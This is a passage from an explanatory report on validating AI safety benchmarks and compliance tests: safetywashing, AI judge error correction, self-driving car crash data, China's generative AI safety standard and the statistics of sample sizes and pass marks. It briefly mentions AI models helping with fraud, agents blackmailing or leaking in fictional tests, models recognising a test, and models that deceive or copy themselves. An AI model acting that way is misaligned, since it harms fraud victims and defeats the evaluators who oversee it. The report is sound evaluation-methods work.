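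Agreement can also come from a shared method. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks whose replies are graded by an AI model with benchmarks graded in other ways. Whether two benchmarks shared this feature strongly predicted how similar their rankings were (coefficient 0.53), but whether they measured the same property did not (−0.06). If the bank's fraud test and the regulator's use the same AI grader, their agreement may reflect the grader more than the chatbots, so the bank should grade by hand.

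### Separation from other properties

A safety score may in fact measure general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested for this in *Safetywashing* (2024), using 26 chat models. They ran the models on 12 capability benchmarks and computed the first principal component of the scores, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. It captured about 71% of that variation, and they used it as each model's general capability score. They then correlated this capability score with the models' results on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher score always meant safer.

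| Benchmark | What a high score should indicate | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| TAP | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

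Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capability. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

The choice of scoring rule alone can determine how closely a metric tracks accuracy. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Across the chat models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, the root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score includes a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so it rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

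A high correlation does not prove that a benchmark is invalid, because some safety properties may improve as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues accept this, and conclude that safety researchers should work on something else in that case. But if more capable models help fraudsters less often, a regulator can accept the lower rate regardless of its cause.

The greater danger with the fraud test is that weak models look safe. A chatbot that agrees to write a bank-call script but writes a hopeless one passes because it has given no usable help. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The chatbot's next version may be just as willing to write the script and better at it. An assessor can tell whether a model passed because it refused or because it lacked the skill by recording refusals and failed attempts separately.

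Later studies support part of the 2024 finding. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability rankings than to one another, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation to capability was negative. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, the set of questions about stereotypes that COMPL-AI uses, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference in correlation was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and the score does not distinguish between these causes.

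The relationship between capability and safety is less clear for agents. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but this weakened to −0.16 when they extended the comparison to 40 models. The "around half" in *Safetywashing* describes the models and benchmarks of 2024, and each new test needs its own check.

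There is also a cheap version of the separation check, which is to run a trivial system through the test. R-Judge, another of the agent benchmarks, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

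$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

With 52.7% of the records unsafe, this comes to 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. Caban cites a similar failure in a benchmark where agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Likewise, a chatbot that refuses everything would pass the fraud test, but adding a set of lawful requests would reveal the problem.

### Prediction of harm in use

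The checks so far compare tests with other tests. The predictive check compares test results with what happens afterwards, and little evidence of this kind exists. Wang and colleagues state that none of the outside measures they used estimates harm in deployment. To check the fraud test this way, an assessor would need scores for many chatbots and, later, the number of frauds people committed with each one. Banks, police and AI companies each hold some of this information, collected for other purposes.

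US regulators have collected such data on self-driving cars for years. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system switched off or a safety driver took over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires manufacturers and operators across the country to report certain crashes. People have used both sources to rank companies, but *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither can support a ranking.

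The simplest reason is that companies drive different distances. Here are invented figures for two of them:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 40 | 10 |
| Miles driven | 20 million | 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 5 |
| Crashes on city streets | 13 | 10 |
| Miles on city streets | 2 million | 2 million |
| Crashes per million city miles | 6.5 | 5 |

By the raw count, company B looks four times as safe. By the rate per mile, company A is well ahead. But A did 90% of its driving on easier roads, and on city streets, where B did all of its driving, B has the lower rate again. (With so few crashes, the last gap could easily be chance.)

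Lin and colleagues describe four mismatches between data like these and a claim that one company is safer.

A metric may lack construct validity because the event it counts does not measure the property of interest. In self-driving car tests, for example, a disengagement is not a crash, and a company that tells its safety drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than a reckless one.

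**Exposure.** A system that operates more has more chances to fail. The NHTSA reports give crash counts without the mileage needed to turn them into rates.

Companies choose their own vehicles, routes and conditions, so a rate applies to the roads and weather in which the company drove. Using it for other conditions requires further evidence.

Self-driving car companies differ in how much they learn about their own crashes. Several reports may describe the same crash, and early reports may be incomplete or unverified. California's earlier reports left out driving in other states, on private roads, and in simulation. The state has since changed its reporting rules, so even one company's figures may not be comparable from year to year.

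The reports can still alert a regulator to a new kind of failure, which is closer to the agencies' purpose in setting them up. California's Department of Motor Vehicles describes its reports as records of individual companies' activity, not as comparisons between companies.

One study offers a better comparison, between crashes in 7.14 million miles of Waymo's driverless trips and benchmarks for human drivers. This supplies the missing mileage, but the result still depends on how well the human benchmark matches Waymo's roads and conditions. Severe crashes are also so rare that showing a difference in them takes hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo was involved in the study because it held the data. Lin and colleagues see this as a general tension, since the organisation with the best evidence often has the most at stake in the result.

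They propose an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator states what a comparison assumes before interpreting the data. The evaluator starts from the claim and works back to the evidence it needs. The right-hand column below applies the contract to the claim that one chatbot leads to less fraud than another.

| Mismatch | What the contract specifies | Fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The property, and why the measured outcome represents it | Money that users obtain by deception with the chatbot's help, since complaints to the company may miss most of it |
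| Exposure | The opportunities for the outcome to occur | Cases per million conversations |
| Domain | The users and conditions that the claim covers | Adults in one country using text chat during one year |
| Data capture | How people find, classify and share cases | The same matching of bank reports to chat records for both companies |
| Governance | Who has the data, who chooses the comparison, and who can check it | An outside auditor with access to both companies' records |

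The contract is a conceptual proposal that Lin and colleagues have not tried out. It can show that a claim lacks support, but it does not require a company to disclose the number of conversations. Its most practical lesson is that companies should record exposure from the start of deployment, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later. A regulator that wants to know in two years whether its fraud test predicts fraud has to decide now what companies should log.

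### Transfer to real conditions

While that evidence accumulates, the assessor can make the test more realistic and check whether the result holds. In Bean and colleagues' review, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used at least some artificial tasks.

Simulated users are one source of error. The experiment Caban cites compared simulated shop customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulation underestimated the AI agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The errors were also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

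For the fraud test, the assessor could pay people to play fraudsters in long conversations and in several languages, then compare the rates. If the chatbot helps on 1% of single English requests and 8% of conversations in Hindi, the 1% is still accurate, but it supports a conclusion only about single English requests. (A model that recognises a test, or a developer that trains for it, can also break the link between the score and real conditions.)

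### Reliability of the graders

A person or a program has to decide which replies count as help. When help is rare, having two graders label the same replies and counting how often they agree is a misleading check. Suppose each grader labels 6 of the 200 replies as help, and they choose entirely different replies. They still agree on 188, or 94%, because neither labeled those replies as help.

Chance-corrected statistics deal with this. Cohen's kappa, for two graders, is

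$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each grader uses each label. Here p_e is 94.2%, so kappa is about −0.03, slightly worse than chance. If the graders had five of their six replies in common, raw agreement would rise only to 99%, but kappa would be 0.83.

In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of harm in mental-health counselling, an AI judge agreed with human annotators on 78% to 87% of replies, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. For any score that decides compliance, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that allows for more graders. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents in his survey, 26 reported no chance-corrected figure. He picked the papers to illustrate particular problems, so that share does not describe the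 whole field.

An AI judge's verdict on the same reply can also change with the language. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge replies in English and in five translations. Some replies answered questions about violence, crime and similar subjects, and others gave advice in regulated fields such as finance. Command A gave the advice the same safety verdict across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09 because it gave nearly every reply the same label. The judges were more consistent on violence and crime, where alpha for safety ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. The choice of judge also partly determines what counts as safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only judge to rate most of the advice unsafe, on the ground that an AI model should not give it.

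Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that alpha can also be misleadingly low when one label dominates. For the fraud test, the assessor can avoid this by checking the graders on a set built so that, say, half of the replies contain usable help.

### Errors of AI judges and how to correct them

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, so the assessor also needs to compare its labels with careful human ones. Overall accuracy is not enough, because it combines false positives, where the judge flags a harmless text, with false negatives, where it misses a harmful one. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), an AI judge matched human labels on 87.6% of 900 texts, but readers cannot tell from that figure how many errors were of each type.

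The balance between missed violations and false alarms varies widely from judge to judge. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, three of the four AI judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, and the fourth did the opposite. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on 596 replies. A model trained to classify harm caught 97% of the harmful replies, while three small general-purpose models caught 6%, 17% and 65%. But the published figures imply that the specialised model also flagged about 16% of the harmless replies. With that judge, a chatbot that never helped with fraud would score about 16% on the fraud test and fail a 2% pass mark. These judges are small and old by current standards. A better one would make fewer errors of both kinds, but a 2% pass mark leaves room for very few.

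If r is the true rate of help, t is the share of helpful replies that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

$$m = t\,r + f\,(1 - r)$$

Suppose an AI judge grades 10,000 replies. The table shows one judge that raises too many false alarms and another that misses too much.

| | Judge with many false alarms | Judge with many misses |
|---|---|---|
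| Replies that really give help | 150 (1.5%) | 300 (3%) |
| Of these, the judge catches | 120 (t = 80%) | 150 (t = 50%) |
| Harmless replies it wrongly flags | 197 (f = 2%) | 19 (f = 0.2%) |
| Measured rate | 3.17% | 1.69% |
| Verdict at a 2% pass mark | Fail, wrongly | Pass, wrongly |

The first judge rarely makes a mistake about a harmless reply, but there are so many harmless replies that its false alarms outnumber its correct detections. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

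$$r = \frac{m - f}{t - f}$$

For the first judge, this gives (3.17% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) = 1.5%, and for the second, (1.69% − 0.2%) / (50% − 0.2%) = 3.0%, so both verdicts are now correct.

In practice, people have to estimate t and f by labeling some replies by hand, and these estimates have their own sampling error. Suppose they label 200 harmless replies and 50 helpful ones, and find the first judge's error rates exactly as in the table. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to about 3.7% for the true rate. Having 10,000 graded replies hardly narrows this interval, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 harmless replies used to estimate f.

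*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the pass mark instead of the measured rate. With the first judge, a true rate of 2% corresponds to a measured rate of 2% + 78% × 2%, or 3.56%. The paper then lowers the mark to allow for uncertainty in t and f, so that a chatbot whose true rate is 2% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. With the same hand-labelled replies, the mark drops to about 1.9%. But a chatbot that never helps would still have a measured rate of about 2% because of false alarms, and would probably fail. Testing a 2% limit with a judge this prone to false alarms requires many more hand-labelled harmless replies.

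When help is rare, it may be easier to have people read everything the judge flags. In the example, they would read 317 replies and find 120 that give help, or 1.2% of the total. Dividing by the judge's 80% catch rate gives an estimated true rate of 1.5%. The human review removes the false alarms, but someone still has to estimate how much the judge misses.

Using the same judge error rates to correct the results for two companies' chatbots can rank them in the wrong order, because one chatbot's replies may be harder to grade. Suppose f is 0.2% for both, but the judge catches 80% of the helpful replies from chatbot A and only 40% of those from chatbot B, which surrounds its scripts with warnings. If the true rates are 2% for A and 3% for B, the measured rates are 1.8% and 1.4%. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 2% for A and 1.5% for B, so B wrongly appears to be the better chatbot.

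*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. Two models answered biology questions from a standard benchmark, and a correction shared between them identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. For one of the judges in that study, the difference t − f, here for correct answers instead of harmful ones, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. The correction divides by this difference, so when the difference is close to zero, small errors in measuring it cause large errors in the result. Fiedler recommends measuring the difference separately for each model before trusting any shared correction, which requires people to label some replies from every chatbot in the comparison.

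## Setting the sample size and the pass mark

Once a test measures the right thing, it still needs a sample size and a pass mark. These depend on each other, because a good score on a small sample may be luck. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, gives figures for both. It sets pass marks for training data, a model's replies and its refusals.

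### The numbers in China's standard

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power and promoting terrorism or obscenity. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two apply to services with stricter needs, such as medical information, and cover replies that are grossly inaccurate or do not help the user. The list does not name fraud.

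Two of the figures are in the main text. A developer must sample each source of training data before collecting from it and again afterwards, and must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of the model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks. The other figures are in Appendix B, which describes how to run the assessment and is labelled "for reference".

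| Test | Drawn from | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check training data | All data of each type (text, images and so on) | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Software checks training data | The same data | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| People check the model's replies | A bank of at least 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Software checks the model's replies | The same bank | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
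| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | A separate bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The main bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the developer chooses the subjects of the remaining 870 or more. The questions that a model should answer cover China's political system, history and culture, along with subjects such as gender and health. Developers update the question banks at least once a month. (Press accounts such as 9to5Mac's put the 2,000 questions and the 95% refusal mark side by side, as if they belonged to one test.)

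The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any filtering. The standard separately requires developers to screen what users type and to employ people to monitor the service, so users should see fewer bad replies than the test finds. The test questions also concentrate on the 31 risks, so a 10% failure rate on them does not mean that 10% of replies in everyday use would be bad.

The 5% rule for data sources doesn't specify a sample size. Suppose that 15% of a website's pages contain prohibited content and a developer checks 20 of them. The site passes if at most one of those pages is bad, which has about an 18% chance of happening. If the developer checked 1,000 pages, the site would have almost no chance of passing. A pass mark without a required sample size therefore lets the developer choose how likely a bad source is to pass by chance.

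### How regulators apply the standard

The T in GB/T marks the standard as recommended, so missing one of its figures does not by itself break the law. The binding rules are China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, which require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The main text of the standard's predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), included an instruction for developers to carry out the assessment and submit a report when they filed. The 2025 text has no such instruction, and its introduction describes the standard as support for filing, testing and evaluation.

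In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide to the 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise explains that developers run the tests themselves and submit their question banks when they file. They can hire an outside agency, but industry insiders said almost nobody did. In practice, the standard's figures may work more like a minimum. According to NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the standard does. NetEase advised developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions, instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

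The authorities also run their own tests. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, reports that companies create test accounts for provincial regulators before release and may have to retrain a model several times before the regulator is satisfied. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that officials ask about political topics and President Xi Jinping. No official source gives the regulators' questions or pass mark.

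By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, and another 955 applications, which call a model that has already been filed, had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 completed filings at the end of 2025, so nearly 500 services completed the process in ten months. But the government publishes only the successes, not the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 90% mark stops anybody. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to fail, since a company whose model falls short adjusts it and tries again.

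The standard may not be strictly enforced. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China text, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when competition is fierce and models change so fast. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who thinks companies can use prohibited training data and conceal it. 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that the first phase of a government campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. This is evidence that regulators act against AI products on a large scale, but not that anyone checks scores against the standard.

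### What 900 passes out of 1,000 can show

Suppose that a regulator took the 90% mark at face value and accepted any system with 900 acceptable replies out of 1,000. Let p be the system's true rate, meaning the share of acceptable replies it would give across all the questions that could have been in the sample. If the questions are independent and the graders make no mistakes, the chance of at least k acceptable replies to n questions is

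$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

A system whose true rate of acceptable replies is exactly 90% would give 900 out of 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, and would reach 900 about 53% of the time. A regulator that wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90% has to set the pass mark at 916, because a system at 90% or below would reach that number no more than 5% of the time.

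| True rate | Chance of 900 or more | Chance of 916 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 53% | 5% |
| 91% | 88% | 27% |
| 92% | 99% | 70% |
| 93% | over 99.9% | 96% |

A false pass occurs when a system passes even though its true rate is below the required one. With a pass mark of 900, a system with a true rate of 89% passes 17% of the time, and more often if the developer may try again with new questions. False passes harm users and people who never used the chatbot, such as someone it defames. A false fail occurs when a system fails even though its true rate is high enough. This first affects the developer, who has to retrain the system and pay for another test. Customers also lose out if a useful product is delayed.

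Raising the pass mark from 900 to 916 reduces false passes but increases false failures. A system at 89%, which falls short of the requirement, passes 0.4% of the time instead of 17%, but a system at 91%, which meets it, fails 73% of the time instead of 12%. A regulator cannot choose between the two marks on statistics alone, but could reasonably use 916 for a harm that nobody can undo and 900 for one that a refund would put right.

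A compliance test can leave a result undecided as well as pass or fail a system. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, compare the pass mark with a confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably consistent with the data. The system passes if the whole interval is above the mark, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is undecided if the interval contains it. With 1,000 questions, a 90% mark and 95% confidence in each direction, a score of 916 or more is a pass and 883 or fewer is a fail. A score between these, such as 900, is undecided, and it is sensible to ask more questions, with the number fixed in advance.

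More questions reduce both errors at once. If a regulator wants a system at p₀ to pass at most 5% of the time and a system at the better rate p₁ to fail at most 5% of the time, it needs roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

questions. Telling 92% from 90% takes about 2,200 and telling 91% from 90% about 9,300, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies for outside evaluators, recommends a calculation of this kind (a power analysis) when choosing a benchmark. It also advises weighing the number of questions and trials against the budget. The guidance is mainly about tests of capability and leaves out refusal testing, but the arithmetic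 is the same.

China's refusal test is weaker evidence than its main test because it uses only 300 questions. A model with a true refusal rate of 95% on questions it should refuse reaches the required 285 refusals about 57% of the time. A model would need to refuse 292 questions, or 97.3%, to give 95% confidence that its true rate is at least 95%. NetEase recommends a similar figure, 97%, but Bit Wise reports this as advice on satisfying regulators, not as a statistical calculation.

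The fraud test, with its 200 requests and 2% limit, is weaker still. It allows up to four replies that give usable help. A chatbot that helps on 4% of requests, twice the limit, still passes about one time in ten. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than 2%, a regulator would need to see no usable help in any of the 200 replies.

### No failures and the rule of three

A perfect score does not prove a rate of zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

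$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, no failures in 200 fraud requests means that the failure rate is probably below 3 divided by 200, or 1.5%. No failures in 1,000 means that it is probably below 0.3%. The rule also gives the smallest sample that could support a given limit. For a limit of 2%, that is 3 divided by 2%, or 150 requests, and the exact answer is 149.

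The smallest possible test, 149 requests with no failures allowed, often fails good systems. A chatbot that helps on 1% of requests, half the 2% limit, passes only about 22% of the time. Allowing a few failures in a larger sample is fairer. At the same 95% confidence, a test can allow one failure in 236 requests or two in 313. With about 1,300 requests and 17 failures allowed, a chatbot that helps on 2% of requests still has less than a 5% chance of passing, while one that helps on 1% passes nearly 90% of the time.

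For rare harms, this arithmetic gives sample sizes too large to test. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The US rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a single death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. That distance would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are somewhat better would take billions of miles, because some deaths will occur and the comparison has to allow for random variation in their number.

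Testing a chatbot costs less than test-driving a car, but the same limit applies. To show that a model gives dangerous help on fewer than one in a million requests, a tester would need to run three million requests without a failure, using a grader that never misses one. The result would also apply only to the version tested. Rules from the Standardization Administration of China require developers to have a mechanism for reassessing a model after an important update, and an update may come within weeks. For failures this rare, a regulator needs evidence other than a count of failures, such as proof that a filter blocks a whole class of requests.

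### Questions that resemble one another

All these figures assume independent questions. Suppose that a developer fills a bank of 1,000 by writing 50 templates and producing 20 versions of each, changing only names and places. A model that mishandles one version will probably mishandle the others. With groups of m questions and a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the effective sample size is

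$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 4.8 and the 1,000 questions carry about as much information as 208 independent ones. The system would then need a score of about 93.4%, not 91.6%, for 95% confidence that its true rate is at least 90%. The same correction applies to the rule of three. If the 200 fraud requests come from 20 templates with ten versions each and ρ is 0.5, a result of no failures puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 8%, not 1.5%.

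This problem arises when the groups of questions in a test are only a sample of those that could have been written, such as questions built from one template or written by one author with a habitual style. China's 31 risk categories do not cause it by themselves, because the test covers all of them and a lucky draw of categories cannot raise the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that more varied questions reduce the risk of shared quirks affecting the result. Testers can also record which questions share a template or an author, which they will need to know to estimate ρ later.

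Asking the same question repeatedly is an extreme case. If a tester sends each of the 200 fraud requests ten times, there are 2,000 replies but still only 200 requests. For this reason *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study that includes safety benchmarks, uses a statistical model in which all replies to one prompt share a common effect. The uncertainty in the average has two parts:

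$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

Here n is the number of questions, k is the number of runs of each, σ_b² is the variance between questions and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same question. Extra runs shrink only the σ_w² term. If the chatbot always helps on 4 of the requests and never on the other 196, ten runs of each request give no more information about fraud requests in general than one.

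*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, reports that a set of language models averaged about 83% on two kinds of task: word problems about simple tables and judgments of whether an argument is logically valid. On the tables, the models answered each question more consistently, but their scores varied more between questions. A tester with money for 1,000 more replies should therefore lean towards new questions for the tables, while repeated runs are more useful for the arguments.

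The guidance also distinguishes two quantities that a single percentage can represent. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider confidence interval because the benchmark's questions are a sample of that population. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

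Chinese developers sample at least 1,000 questions from a bank that may hold only 2,000. If the claim is about the bank, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points either way, because the sample contains half of the questions. If the claim is about everything users might ask on these subjects, the margin is at least 1.9 points. That figure also assumes the bank resembles a random selection of such questions, which is a strong assumption when the developer wrote them. A regulator presumably cares about the broader claim, so it should use the wider interval.

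For the wider claim, NIST prefers a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. In tests with 22 language models on three benchmarks, it usually gave narrower intervals than a plain average. It needs more assumptions about the data, though it offers ways to check some of them. For a legal pass mark, a plain average with a correct interval may still be better, because a developer that fails will want to check the calculation. None of this guidance sets a pass mark, and the companion draft described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is also voluntary.

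### Where a 10% failure allowance fits

China's main test applies one allowance for failures to 31 very different risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on the promotion of terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that fails all 25 and makes no other mistakes scores 97.5%. A model could fail every question on four such risks and still score about 90%.

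The refusal test does not close this gap. If 20 of the 500 questions in the bank are on terrorism, a sample of 300 includes about 12 of them. The test allows 15 wrong answers, so a model could fail all 12 and still pass. These examples use the smallest permitted banks, and the regulators' own questions might well catch a model that meets the published pass marks.

A 10% allowance is reasonable when a single failure does little damage and the user can see it, as with "unreliable content" that does not help the user, the last of the 31 risks. The allowance makes less sense for a defamatory statement, which harms somebody outside the conversation, and very little for instructions that one reader could use to kill many people. The number of uses also matters. If a million people ask a service about a subject each day, a 10% failure rate means 100,000 bad replies daily. For fraud, even the 2%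 limit would allow 2,000 usable scripts per 100,000 requests, and each script can be sent to thousands of victims.

China's list does not name the gravest harms. The 2024 document from TC260 urged developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard dropped that passage, so it states no failure allowance for any of these.

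The obvious fix, a separate strict pass mark for every risk, requires a very large test. By the rule of three, showing that each of the 31 failure rates is below 1% takes about 300 questions per risk with no failures, or 9,300 in total. A model that fails on one question in 1,000, ten times better than the limit, would answer all 9,300 without a failure only about once in 10,000 attempts. Allowing some failures in a larger sample would be fairer to such a model but would require even more questions. A regulator will probably have to set strict marks only for the few worst risks and judge the rest by their average.

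### Combined scores

The same problem appears on a larger scale when an assessor merges results on different requirements into one compliance score. Assessors usually take a weighted average, as in the fraud test when some frauds count for more than others. Suppose a chatbot scores 0.60 on resisting fraud, 0.98 on privacy and 0.97 on equal treatment. With weights of 20%, 40% and 40%, its total is 0.90, which meets a pass mark of 0.90, but with equal weights its total falls to 0.85 and it fails. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides whether the chatbot's poor fraud score makes it fail.

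*Who judges the judges?* prevents this by setting a minimum score for each criterion. With a minimum of 0.90 for fraud, the example chatbot fails whatever the weights. But the scores come from AI judges, and the four small ones in that study agreed with the reference answers only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time. Changing the order of the questions could lower a judge's agreement by up to 25 percentage points.

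China's standard also requires a system to pass every test. This prevents a high refusal rate from making up for bad replies, but it raises the chance of failing overall. A system exactly at the mark on all four tests of replies and refusals would pass them all only about 9% of the time if the samples were independent. Systems therefore need to score comfortably above each mark, which may be what the regulator wants.

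Even with equal weights, a compliance score depends on the method of averaging. Sokolov and colleagues computed scores for a model that predicts whether bank customers will repay their loans, combining measures of its accuracy, explainability and robustness. The ordinary average gave 0.631. A geometric mean, which penalises low values, gave 0.535, and a root mean square, which favours high ones, gave 0.699. A fourth method, which measures distance from an ideal result, gave 0.380. A rule that required "a compliance score of 0.6" without naming the method would not settle whether this model passes.

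Their main contribution is to put a confidence interval around the combined score. It is tempting to work out the uncertainty of each component and combine them as if they were independent. But assessors often compute all the components from the same test cases, so an unusually easy sample can raise every one of them together. For p components that contribute equally to the uncertainty, with an average correlation of ρ̄ between their errors, the true variance is

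$$1 + (p-1)\bar{\rho}$$

times the variance that the independence assumption gives. With three components and an average correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6 and the interval should be about 26% wider.

In one illustration, two loan models stand in for two AI agents working in sequence, and the combined score is the product of their scores, 0.913 × 0.906 = 0.827. Both scores come from the same 300 customers, and their errors have a correlation of 0.71. The correct 95% interval runs from 0.787 to 0.867. Assuming independence gives 0.796 to 0.857, which is 23.6% too narrow. At a pass mark of 0.79, the narrow interval would give a pass, while the correct one would leave the case undecided. At most pass marks, both intervals would give the same verdict. In several of the loan results, assuming independence instead made the interval too wide, by up to 3%.

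If the combined score is the lowest component score, the correlations have no effect as long as one component is clearly the worst. When two are nearly tied for last, the usual intervals become unreliable, and Sokolov and colleagues recommend looking at each component's interval. An assessor who uses minimums should probably do that even when there is no near tie.

A confidence interval does not correct for badly chosen weights. The chatbot with 0.60 on fraud could have a total of 0.90 with a tiny margin of error, and the weakness would still not show in the total. Even official testers have not settled how to weight indicators. NIST has piloted its own composite index, CoRIx, but still lists the weighting of indicators and the treatment of measurement uncertainty as future work.

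Sokolov and colleagues propose issuing each score with a signed certificate that records the test sample, the method, the component scores, their correlations and the interval. Their worked example, from a simulated system that checks an agent's actions before and after it takes them, has a score of 0.808 and an interval of 0.768 to 0.847. With a pass mark of 0.75, the agent's action goes ahead. With a pass mark of 0.80, the score alone would pass, but the interval contains the mark, so the case goes to further review. The certificate expires after 90 days, when someone has to measure the system again.

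## Setting a limit on the risk of harm

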